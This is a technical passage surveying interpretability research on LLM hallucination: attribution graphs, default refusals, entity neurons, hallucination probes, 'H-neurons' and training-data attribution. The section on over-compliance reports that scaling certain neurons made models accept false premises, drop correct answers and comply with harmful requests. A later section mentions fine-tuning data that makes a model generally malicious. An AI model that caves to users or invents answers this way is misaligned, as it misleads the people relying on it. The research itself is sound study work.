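A feature's input is the sum of the arrows into it, and the feature becomes active if that sum passes its threshold. The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers group similar features by hand and label the groups. Then they change those features in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

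The last step is essential because the replacement model is a rough copy. Ameisen and colleagues left out the easy prompts when they tested the replacement for an 18-layer model, and its most likely next token matched the original's on only 50 per cent of the rest. The added corrections make the output match on the chosen prompt, but the graph does not show where they come from. The attention weights are also held constant, so the graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads moved it. That is a serious gap for late-site failures, in which the heads select the wrong attribute.

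### The default to decline

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model had no information about the name Michael Batkin, and when they asked which sport he plays, it replied that it could find no record of him. Without the conversation format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball".

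The graph for the refusal contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in any user-assistant conversation switched this group on, so the model declines by default in a conversation. Features for unfamiliar names activated the group further. When the researchers asked about Michael Jordan instead, features for known entities and known answers suppressed the group, and the model replied "Basketball".

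The third case is a real hallucination. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It declined the same question about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's own authors. In the Karpathy run, several of the known-answer features from the Jordan example were active, though more weakly. Invented numbers show how that could be enough:

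| Input to the "can't answer" features | Batkin | Jordan | Karpathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| From conversation features | +3.0 | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| From unfamiliar-name features | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| From known-answer features | 0 | −4.0 | −2.8 |
| Sum | 4.5 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

With a threshold of 1, the model refuses only for Batkin's name. It recognises Karpathy's name, which is enough to suppress the default refusal even though it has not retrieved any of his papers, and it then gives a plausible guess.

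Interventions supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the known-answer features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. Suppressing those features in the Karpathy prompt eventually produced a refusal. Halving the −2.8 in the table would have the same effect. But activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

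The account also assumes that Haiku had no reliable memory of any paper by Karpathy. If it had stored one but failed to recall it, the false answer would have a second cause. An investigator could look for that cause with the passage tests used in knowledge profiling.

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from attribution graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Tracing one prompt of a few dozen words also takes hours of human work, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The study therefore shows that a misplaced sense of familiarity can cause a hallucination, but not how often it does.

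### When a model detects an unknown name and answers anyway

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones such as Norlandia (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026). From layer 5 onwards a probe separated the two perfectly, yet the model still made up answers to about 70 per cent of questions about invented entities. The direction in activation space that detects an invented name was about 83 degrees from the direction that produces a refusal, so pushing the activations along the first moves them very little along the second.

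Galeone and colleagues also found a sparse-autoencoder feature that was active on 88 per cent of the invented names and none of the real ones, but multiplying its activation by up to 50 did not change the refusals. Ferrando and colleagues made the same model decline nearly every question by steering with features from the middle of the network. Two differences may explain why the results differ. Galeone and colleagues' feature is in layer 22 of 26, so few layers remain to act on it. Multiplication also leaves an inactive feature at zero, whereas steering adds the feature's direction whether or not the feature is active. The failed intervention is therefore evidence against that particular feature as a cause of refusals, but weaker evidence against the general account.

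Steering can also look more successful than it is. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found activation directions in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, that turned most invented answers into the opening words of a refusal. Only about a third of these openings led to complete refusals. In the rest, the model went back to answering. Writing the opening words into the response, without changing any activations, produced the same proportion of complete refusals. Steering the opposite way turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact. The directions therefore affect how the model begins its answer, not which facts it has.

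Ferrando and colleagues identified refusals by searching for stock phrases, so some of the responses they counted as refusals may have gone on to give an answer. This is less likely because they used large pushes. Kazei found that Gemma 2 2B completed 87 per cent of its refusals when the push was larger than the activation vector, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when it was smaller.

Kazei's test questions also show that a refusal may have little to do with missing knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 of 784 questions, and all 147 concerned events after its training data ended. Nearly every such question mentioned a year. On 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, the model was wrong two thirds of the time and never declined. When asked who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony, it confidently named the wrong man. Its refusals may depend on cues such as a recent date,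 much as Haiku's depended on an unfamiliar name.

### Neurons for single entities

The early layers have to identify the subject before they can supply facts about it. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that do this for one entity each. For 200 well-known people and places, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and steadily to the name. With $z$ as a neuron's activation relative to ordinary text, they ranked neurons by

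$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of the top neurons were in the first six layers. The neuron for Barack Obama was in layer 2. When the researchers reversed and tripled its activation, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Across the 200 entities, 131 neurons passed this kind of test.

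They also tried to supply an entity without naming it. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average activation of many entities, and then activated one entity's neurons. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, a correct first token was among the model's five most likely tokens in 63.3 per cent of cases. The figure was 1.8 per cent with the average alone or with another entity's neuron. Activating a single neuron was enough for 41 of 79 entities.

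The same neuron usually ranked first for misspellings of Obama's name, and the result was similar for acronyms of the FBI and for names of Paris in other languages. Such a neuron therefore responds to the entity more than to a particular spelling. This is consistent with the unknown-entity feature's response to "Michael Joordan", which was found in a different model. The ranking also shows only which neuron responds most consistently to a name, and a misspelling could still weaken the response enough for the name to seem unfamiliar.

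The causal results were weaker in the other six models tested, and the entities were all popular. Yona and colleagues also chose the strength of each injection separately, which probably made the success rate higher than a fixed strength would have. The experiments start from answers the model gets right. To apply the method to a false answer, an investigator could check whether the subject's neuron is active in the failed run, and activate it if it is not. If the model then gave the correct answer, that would suggest it had failed to identify the subject at the early site.

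Steering may not carry over between languages as well as the neurons seem to. In an informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the experimenter added the thousands of features active for Michael Jordan but not for Michael Batkin to a prompt about Batkin's sport. At double strength, the probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent, making it the top answer, but at five times the strength it fell to 1.6 per cent. In Arabic, the same kind of steering made the word for "ball" more likely at normal strength but suppressed it at double strength. Features from the Eiffel Tower still worked at double strength in Arabic, though they steered the model towards Dubai, its wrong answer for the tower's location.

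The Jordan features probably include many that represent basketball itself, so this does not isolate the effect of recognising a name. Switching them off lowered the probability of "basketball" in the Jordan prompt by about 30 percentage points, but switching off the same number of random features had nearly the same effect.

### Features that predict errors without causing them

Anyone who compares right and wrong answers will nearly always find features that differ between them. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tested whether such features cause the errors in Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. They used eight multiple-choice datasets, whose fixed options let them measure exactly how far an intervention moved the model towards or away from the correct answer.

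Features at the last token of the prompt predicted wrong answers with an average score of 0.715, where chance is 0.5. Many tracked something else, such as the letter of the correct option, the layout of the prompt or the topic. The researchers therefore varied the layout and the order of the options and discarded features that depended too much on either. About 2,200 of more than 81,000 candidates passed. The researchers tested 55 features by switching them off, setting them to their average or raising them. They chose these features partly for their direct effect on the scores of the answers.

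When the researchers changed features in the text of the question or the options, 0.189 per cent of wrong answers became right, compared with 0.058 per cent for random features. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but only 35 answers were corrected in about 41,000 interventions, and the same interventions turned 36 right answers wrong. The 35 corrections may cover fewer than 35 questions, because the researchers tried five interventions on each pair of feature and question. The features also did not reliably push the answer in the same direction after the researchers reordered the options or reworded the prompt.

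They also tested features chosen by HalluSAE, a method for detecting hallucinations. These features shifted answer scores much more but did not correct significantly more errors, and 95.5 per cent of them failed the test for dependence on layout, topic and similar factors. A feature can therefore predict errors and strongly affect the model's output without causing its wrong answers.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so their results do not rule out that groups of features cause these errors together. Lindsey and colleagues changed whole groups in the Karpathy example and still needed unusually strong interventions. An investigator who finds a suspicious feature should test it together with related ones and repeat the test with the question reworded.

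## Probes and neurons that predict hallucination, and how to test them

A good prediction score is not enough to support a localization claim, such as some researchers' conclusion that hallucination depends on a small set of neurons or on a single direction in activation space. Probes often predict false answers well, but a probe can weigh thousands of activations together. When Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed error-predicting features one at a time, they corrected almost no errors.

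### Building a hallucination probe

To build a hallucination probe, the investigator labels a model's replies as true or false and fits a linear classifier to the activations $h$ at a chosen layer and token,

$$P(\text{false} \mid h) = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and training sets $w$ and $b$. The usual measure on held-out replies is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false answer scores higher than a randomly chosen true one. Chance is 0.5.

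How well a probe predicts hallucination depends on which layer it reads. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found that the best layer in three models of about 7 billion parameters was the 14th, 16th or 18th, depending on the model. Probes on the best layer averaged 0.952, compared with 0.941 for the middle layer and 0.918 for the last. An investigator who tries every layer on the test data and reports the best score will overstate the result, so they have to choose the layer using only training data.

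The choice of token can matter even more. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared token positions in models reading finished answers. Averaging the activations over the whole answer gave 0.73 to 0.80, while the second-to-last token alone gave 0.63 to 0.70.

Their work also shows why the held-out test is essential. A probe on all 5,120 dimensions of one model's state scored 0.9995 at separating the 15,090 answers it was trained on, but only 0.801 on new ones. Compressing the state to 512 dimensions before fitting the probe raised the score on new answers to 0.894.

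In 2019 Hewitt and Liang showed that a probe can do well even on arbitrary labels, by memorizing which input goes with which label. Investigators can check for this with a control task, training the same probe on random labels and comparing the scores. Lee and colleagues' probes fell to 0.500 on random labels, so they had not simply memorized. But shuffling the labels also removes any link between falsehood and features such as answer length, so shortcuts of that kind need separate checks. Length alone scored between 0.51 and 0.61 on their datasets, far below the probes.

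Even a probe that passes these checks supports conclusions only about questions like those in the test.

### Finding the H-neurons

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) claimed that fewer than one in a thousand neurons predict hallucination and also influence behaviour. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered incorrectly, without ever declining. Another model marked the words in each reply that gave the answer, since a phrase such as "The answer is" can't be false.

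For neuron $j$ at token $t$, they measured

$$\text{CETT}_{j,t} = \frac{\|h_t^{(j)}\|}{\|h_t\|}$$

where $h_t$ is the output of the feed-forward layer and $h_t^{(j)}$ is what neuron $j$ adds to it. This is the size of a contribution and ignores its direction, so two neurons that cancel each other can both score highly.

They then trained a linear classifier to respond only to the answer words of false replies. An L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$, grows with the absolute size of every weight $\theta_j$ and drives most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly nine of them, out of about 459,000 neurons.

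The table gives the percentage accuracy of these classifiers on balanced test sets. The second figure in each cell is the accuracy with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia questions | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |
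| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 / 68.4 | 74.3 / 66.9 | 96.7 / 69.6 |

The selected neurons clearly predict better than random ones on real questions. But random neurons also beat chance, so some of the signal is spread widely through the network. The last column is harder to interpret because the right response to a question about an invented medicine is to decline, so a probe could do well there just by distinguishing answers from refusals. That may be why random neurons reach 80.9 per cent in Mistral. In Llama 3.1 8B the selected neurons did worse than chance.

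### The over-compliance reading

Gao and colleagues tested what the neurons do by multiplying their activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models more often accepted false premises (such as that cats have feathers), followed passages containing false information, dropped correct answers when challenged, and complied with harmful requests. The trend was uneven, and the smallest model's tendency to drop correct answers when challenged rose and then fell.

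Gao and colleagues interpret this as over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user even when that means being untruthful or unsafe. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user asked for one.

This reading is plausible, but the evidence has gaps. The paper uses random neurons as a baseline for prediction but describes none for the scaling. Scaling any group of neurons threefold might damage a model's judgement and make it accept more nonsense. Damage doesn't explain the results with false passages well, though, because a model has to read a passage competently to pick the answer the passage supports. The neurons may also increase reliance on the prompt in general, which is what a user wants when asking for a summary.

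They also applied the classifiers, without retraining, to the base versions of the conversational models. The classifiers still ranked false answers above true ones more often than chance, so the activity that predicts errors predates fine-tuning. Testing whether it already affected compliance at that stage would require running the scaling experiment on the base models.

### Five checks on a localization claim

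*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it, then applied five checks. The neurons again detected hallucination, with nine giving an AUROC of 0.811 on trivia questions and eight giving 0.974 on biomedical ones.

The first three checks ask whether the selected neurons are special:

| Questions (Gemma 3 4B) | Neurons selected | Correlated above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | Overlap between resamples | Also top-ranked under an L2 penalty |
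|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| Biomedical | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| Web searches | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close substitute that the classifier did not select. The overlap between two selections is the number of neurons they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. With an overlap of 0.47, two selections of ten neurons share six or seven, even though both come from resamples of the same data.

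The L1 penalty explains much of this. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same activation, and the classifier needs a total weight of 1 on them. The L1 penalty is $|1| + |0| = 1$ if A gets all the weight and $|0.5| + |0.5| = 1$ if the two split it evenly. Because these are equal, small accidents in the data determine which neuron is selected when the activations are only nearly identical. An L2 penalty adds up squares instead, so it is 1 if A gets all the weight and $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ if the two split it. The L2 method therefore spreads the weight over both neurons, so it returns different neurons from the L1 method even though the two predict equally well.

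If two parts of a model, A and B, each push it towards a false answer, a probe on A alone detects the push, and switching A off weakens it. An investigator who had picked B would have found the same, so neither result shows that the behaviour depends on A in particular.

The fourth check switched off a separate selection of nine neurons, which lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 0.496 to 0.472. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 0.482, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the selected neurons. In the medical model, switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while switching off random ones raised it by 1.8. Cavus and colleagues count the trivia result as confirmation of a causal effect because the drop was statistically significant. But their significance tests compare switching neurons off with no intervention, which is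 the wrong comparison for a claim about particular neurons.

Switching these neurons off also lowered accuracy, when it should have raised it if they caused false answers. One possible explanation, consistent with the over-compliance reading, is that the model guessed less and declined more. Because the scoring counted refusals as errors, the model would then have lost its lucky guesses. Another is that Gao and colleagues kept only neurons with positive weights, whereas Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, which can include neurons more active during correct answers. A third is that the neurons may be useful to the model in general. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 0.490, but Cavus and colleagues did not test other abilities. Counting correct, false and declined answers separately would resolve much of this uncertainty.

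The fifth check compared the neurons selected on each of the three datasets. The trivia and biomedical selections shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, but no neuron was selected on all three.

### Transfer to other kinds of question

A probe trained on trivia might detect falsehood in general or only errors about trivia. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers of the same kind on six domains in five models and tested each on every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains.

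Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. That may be right, but the domains also differ in what counts as an error. In the financial test the model labels the sentiment of a sentence, and in the code test it says whether a program has a security flaw. A wrong label in either test is hardly a hallucination. If a model's errors are mostly cases in which it said "yes", a probe can succeed by detecting "yes", and it will then fail on a task where "no" is the usual mistake. This could explain why some probes scored far below chance on another domain, such as 0.210 for a code probe on moral questions. The best transfer, about 0.7, was between law and science. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is due to shared reasoning, but it could also be because both tests are multiple choice.

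Probes transferred better between sets of short factual questions. A probe that Cavus and colleagues trained on trivia scored 0.868 on biomedical questions. An investigator can probably reuse a probe on questions of the same form, but should collect new labels for anything else.

Vaddi and Vaddi also switched off each domain's neurons in three models. The rate of false answers changed by 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues measured compliance, not accuracy, so the two results don't conflict. But these results and the small drop in the five-step check give little reason to think that these neurons control whether an ordinary factual answer is true.

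### One direction instead of a few neurons

Perhaps the signal is simple but lies along a direction that runs through many neurons. Lee and colleagues tested this with true and false answers written in advance, which the models only read. They averaged the activations for each group and took the difference,

$$\delta = \mu_{\text{false}} - \mu_{\text{true}}$$

which they call the mean shift. Scoring answers by their position along $\delta$ alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, against 0.952 for a probe on the full state. When they removed $\delta$ from the activations, detection fell to 0.499.

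That collapse is close to a mathematical certainty. Subtracting the part of every activation that lies along $\delta$ gives the two groups the same average, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to tell them apart by. This would happen even if the original signal had many independent sources. The 0.834 is better evidence that one direction holds much of the signal, and the gap between 0.834 and 0.952 shows how much that direction misses.

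The signal was also spread over the coordinates of the state. A hundred random coordinates were enough to reach 0.840. When the researchers changed the training examples, only four of the 20 highest-ranked coordinates stayed in the top 20, the same instability as among the H-neurons.

$\delta$ is also not a general direction for falsehood, because the directions from different datasets were nearly at right angles. In a small trial on answers the model generated itself, the direction from prewritten answers scored 0.477, slightly below chance. A probe trained on prewritten falsehoods therefore needs testing on a model's own answers before anyone uses it to explain that model's errors.

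### Detection without correction

If a direction in a model's activations caused hallucination, shifting the activations the opposite way should make answers more truthful. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried this in seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They found the direction that separated right from wrong answers to 500 trivia questions, then added multiples of it to the activations just before the model began its answer. They tested six strengths in each model, and none of them turned a wrong answer into a right one.

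The test was hard to pass because a push that is the same for every question can't supply the name of a particular band or city. At best it could make the model decline, which counted as a failure here, or help it recall something it had stored. The push also covered only a single layer and position. Roy and colleagues report only corrections, not how often an answer changed at all, so zero corrections in all 42 settings could mean that the push was too weak to matter or strong enough to ruin the text.

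On multiple-choice questions, Lee and colleagues did find that removing their direction made one model's choices more truthful and reinforcing it made them less truthful. The options already contain the right answer, so the model doesn't have to retrieve it.

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, tried to get closer to causes by choosing features for their effect on the output. They describe hallucination as a phase transition, in which the model's state moves away from the average state for true answers, most sharply in late layers. Within the layers where this gap grows, they scored each sparse-autoencoder feature by

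$$C_i = s_i\, d_i^\top (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{correct}})$$

where $s_i$ is the feature's activation, $d_i$ its direction, and each $u$ is the direction that raises the probability of the wrong or correct token. They trained a probe on the top 100 of 131,072 features.

A high score means that a feature directly favours the wrong word over the right one, but something must do this whenever a model says the wrong word. If a model answers "The Smiths" instead of "Oasis", a feature that represents The Smiths will score highly without explaining why the model chose that band. The score also omits any effect a feature has through later layers. These limits are consistent with Nourbakhsh and colleagues' finding that features chosen this way did little to correct errors.

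### Probes that read another model's text

Rathmayr and colleagues probed a second model, the observer, rather than the model that wrote the answer. The observer reads a source passage, a question and the other model's answer, and the probe uses the observer's activations to predict whether human annotators marked the answer as containing claims that the passage does not support. Across four observers, the probe's AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894. When the researchers asked the same observers whether anything was unsupported, the observers' replies scored only 0.418 to 0.728. The researchers tried a single prompt, so better wording might narrow the gap, but the observers' activations clearly held information that their replies did not express.

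The answers came from six models with error rates from 9 to 56 per cent, so a probe could beat chance just by identifying which model wrote an answer. The best probe averaged 0.857 when scored separately on each model's answers. Leaving one model's answers out of the training data lowered the score by at most about 0.02. Transfer was uneven here too, with scores of 0.84 to 0.94 on another benchmark's questions and 0.64 to 0.70 on its summaries.

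This is one of the few probes available to someone outside the company that runs a closed model. It detects failures of faithfulness but can't show why the first model wrote the unsupported claim, because it doesn't use that model's activations. It should also make investigators careful with ordinary probes, because some of what those probes detect may be visible to any competent reader of the answer and have nothing to do with how the model produced it.

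### When the activations may hold nothing to detect

All these methods assume that false answers leave some trace inside the model. They may often leave none. A model that learned a popular misconception from thousands of pages could compute much the same thing when repeating it as when stating a fact. With equal numbers of true and false answers, the best accuracy that any classifier can reach is

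$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{TV}(P_{\text{true}}, P_{\text{false}})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two groups of activations have identical distributions and 1 if they never overlap. When the distance is small, a more elaborate probe won't help.

A weak probe is poor evidence that a model's internal states lack information about hallucination. Roy and colleagues' best probes scored only 0.58 to 0.73. In every model with at least 410 million parameters, a much simpler measure, the average probability the model gave to its own words, did better. For Pythia 6.9B, this measure scored 0.761 and the probe scored 0.660. The model computes those probabilities from its internal states, so the states held information that the probe missed. Part of the reason may be that the probe read one position while the probabilities covered the whole answer.

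The successful probes don't refute the argument either. Gao and colleagues trained on questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten, but those could be ten different wrong answers, and when answers vary that much, the model's internal activations probably reflect uncertainty too. The argument is about errors that a model repeats with confidence, which semantic entropy also misses. To test this, one could collect false answers that a model gives in the same form every time, match them with true answers of equal confidence, and train probes at several layers to tell the two apart. If all the probes stayed near chance, that would support the argument for those errors.

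## Estimating which training examples shaped an answer

A model that learned a popular misconception from thousands of pages may repeat it with nothing unusual in its activations. An investigator needs training-data attribution to find those pages. This method estimates how an output would change if particular training examples were removed or weighted differently. The mathematics is the same for text and images.

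### Leaving one example out

To compare a model with one retrained without example $z$, an investigator needs an output measure $\phi$, a number that captures the behaviour and varies smoothly with the model's weights $\theta$. For the model that gives Obama's inauguration date instead of Biden's, $\phi$ could be $\log \frac{p(o')}{p(o)}$, with Obama's date as $o'$ and Biden's as $o$. For a diffusion model, it could be the error in predicting the noise added to a particular picture. With $\theta^*$ as the weights after full training and $\theta_{-z}$ as the weights after training without $z$, the leave-one-out effect is

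$$\Delta(z) = \phi(\theta_{-z}) - \phi(\theta^*)$$

In the inauguration example, a negative effect means that the document had pushed the model towards the wrong date.

Besides requiring a lot of compute, retraining gives noisy results. Two training runs on identical data produce different models because the initial weights and the order of the examples are random. The effect of one document among billions can easily be smaller than that difference. Averaging over many runs reduces the noise, and researchers use such averages to define counterfactual memorization, but each additional run requires more compute.

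### The influence function

Influence functions avoid retraining by considering a tiny change in an example's weight. Training minimises the average loss over all $n$ examples, $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. If example $z$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$, training minimises $J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta)$ instead. At the new minimum $\theta_\varepsilon$ the gradient is zero:

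$$\nabla J(\theta_\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\varepsilon) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. It records how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Solving for $\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}$ and multiplying by the gradient of $\phi$ gives the influence of $z$:

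$$I(z) = -\nabla \phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

Removing $z$ takes away a weight of $1/n$, so the estimated leave-one-out effect is $-I(z)/n$. The formula comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017.

This estimate can be checked by hand on a model with a single weight. Suppose training fits $\theta$ to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss $L(x, \theta) = \frac{1}{2}(x - \theta)^2$. The best value is the mean, 4, and $\phi$ is $\theta$ itself. For the example 10, the gradient of the loss is $4 - 10 = -6$. The Hessian and the gradient of $\phi$ are both 1, so the influence is 6 and the estimated effect of removing the 10 is $-6/4 = -1.5$. The true effect is $-2$, because the mean falls from 4 to 2.

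The estimate understates the change because it uses the curvature of all four examples. Removing the 10 leaves only three quarters of that curvature, so the true change is $-1.5/0.75 = -2$. For a mean of $n$ numbers, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the true effect, so this particular error shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

The effects of removing examples one at a time don't always add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose four numbers, including 3 and 10, have a mean of 4. Removing only the 3 raises the mean by 0.33, and removing only the 10 lowers it by 2. Those changes add up to a drop of 1.67, but removing both numbers lowers the mean by 2.5. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn that document scores also don't add up. This matters whenever the suspected cause is a group, such as every page that repeats a misconception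 or all of one artist's pictures.

Many papers use the loss on the answer as $\phi$ and leave out the minus sign, so a high score means the example made the answer more probable. An investigator should check the sign convention before comparing scores from different tools.

### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, which makes it far too large to store or invert. The derivation also assumes that training ended at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers of large models usually stop training before reaching one, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the usual repairs to the Hessian change what the formula estimates, so that it no longer matches leave-one-out retraining.

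The crudest approximation replaces $H$ with the identity matrix, so the estimate only compares two gradients. K-FAC keeps more of the curvature by treating each layer separately and building that layer's part of the Hessian from two much smaller matrices. EK-FAC refines this by correcting the scale of the result.

A third approach shrinks the gradients first. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which turns billions of numbers into a much shorter list while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. It then estimates the curvature from these short lists. The method works only to the extent that the model behaves like a linear function of its weights near their trained values.

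Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, developed this approach into TrackStar, which they ran on an 8-billion-parameter model and its whole training corpus of 160 billion tokens. Each example becomes a vector

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2} P\, \frac{\nabla L(z, \theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

and the score of a training example is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the query's. Dividing by $\sqrt{V}$, the typical size of each weight's gradient, stops a few extreme weights from dominating. The random matrix $P$ cuts the gradient to 65,536 numbers. $R$ plays the part of the Hessian, and Chang and colleagues estimate it partly from the test questions, so that it also plays down whatever all the questions share, such as the wording "is located in the following country". The cosine ignores a gradient's length, because otherwise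 a few training examples with huge gradients would rank near the top for every question.

The corpus needs processing only once, since the stored vectors serve any later question.

### Following the training run

Influence functions use only the final weights. Trajectory-based methods follow the training run step by step, so they don't have to assume that it reached a minimum. Suppose example $z$ took part in the update at step $s$, and training ended at step $T$. Leaving $z$ out of that one update changes the final loss on a test question $q$ by approximately

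$$\eta_s\, \nabla L(q, \theta_T)^\top \left[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_t H_t)\right] \nabla L(z, \theta_s)$$

where $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, and $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. The product carries the change through the rest of training. In the example of the mean, with a Hessian of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the change by 0.9, and after ten steps about 35 per cent of it remains. TracIn, a simpler method, just adds up gradient comparisons at saved checkpoints.

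The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but nearly all modern models use AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and rescales the step for each weight. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, derived a version for AdamW. They then repeated training runs with one example left out of one update and compared the true effects with the estimates. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an uninformative one:

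| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.090 |

The last row shows the largest relative improvement, 500 per cent, but the scores are still nearly useless. The remaining error comes mostly from treating each step as linear. It grows with the learning rate and the number of steps left to run, which is discouraging for pretraining, where both are usually large. The test is also narrow, because an example left out of one update can still influence the model through a second pass over the data or a copy elsewhere in the corpus.

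### Influence on an internal concept

All these methods trace one particular output, and a top-ranked document may share its wording and little else. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the output measure to

$$\phi(\theta) = v^\top a(x; \theta)$$

where $a$ is the activation at some layer and $v$ is the direction of a probe or a sparse-autoencoder feature. The influence formula then estimates which examples made the model represent the concept more strongly.

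Concept Influence was tested on four fine-tuning datasets in which half of the examples were bad, such as wrong medical advice. Training on such data can make a model generally malicious. Removing the examples that Concept Influence ranked highest and retraining reduced this malicious behavior more than removing those that ordinary influence functions ranked highest.

A much faster variant skips gradients and scores each document by how strongly it activates the direction. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions, and the results were often about as good. But a document can activate the direction strongly even if training on it doesn't change the model, because the model would already have produced much the same text.

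For hallucination, $v$ could be the known-entity feature in Gemma 2, used to look for fine-tuning examples that taught the model to answer questions about unfamiliar names. The direction must first be tested to see whether it causes the errors, because if it only predicts them, the documents that shaped it may have nothing to do with them.

### Searching the corpus for matching text

*OLMoTrace*, the tool that traced phrases about Celine Dion to the training corpus, works differently. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built it for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows. The tool can then find a phrase much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary, even among 4.6 trillion tokens.

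For each answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest word-for-word matches in the training data and keeps those made of the least common words. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard search formula that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for a 450-token answer.

The search is fast because it uses nothing from the model except its answer. In one example, OLMo solved a combinatorics competition problem, and a line of its arithmetic appeared verbatim in the training data, though the model may have worked it out independently. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output or as evidence that the output is true.

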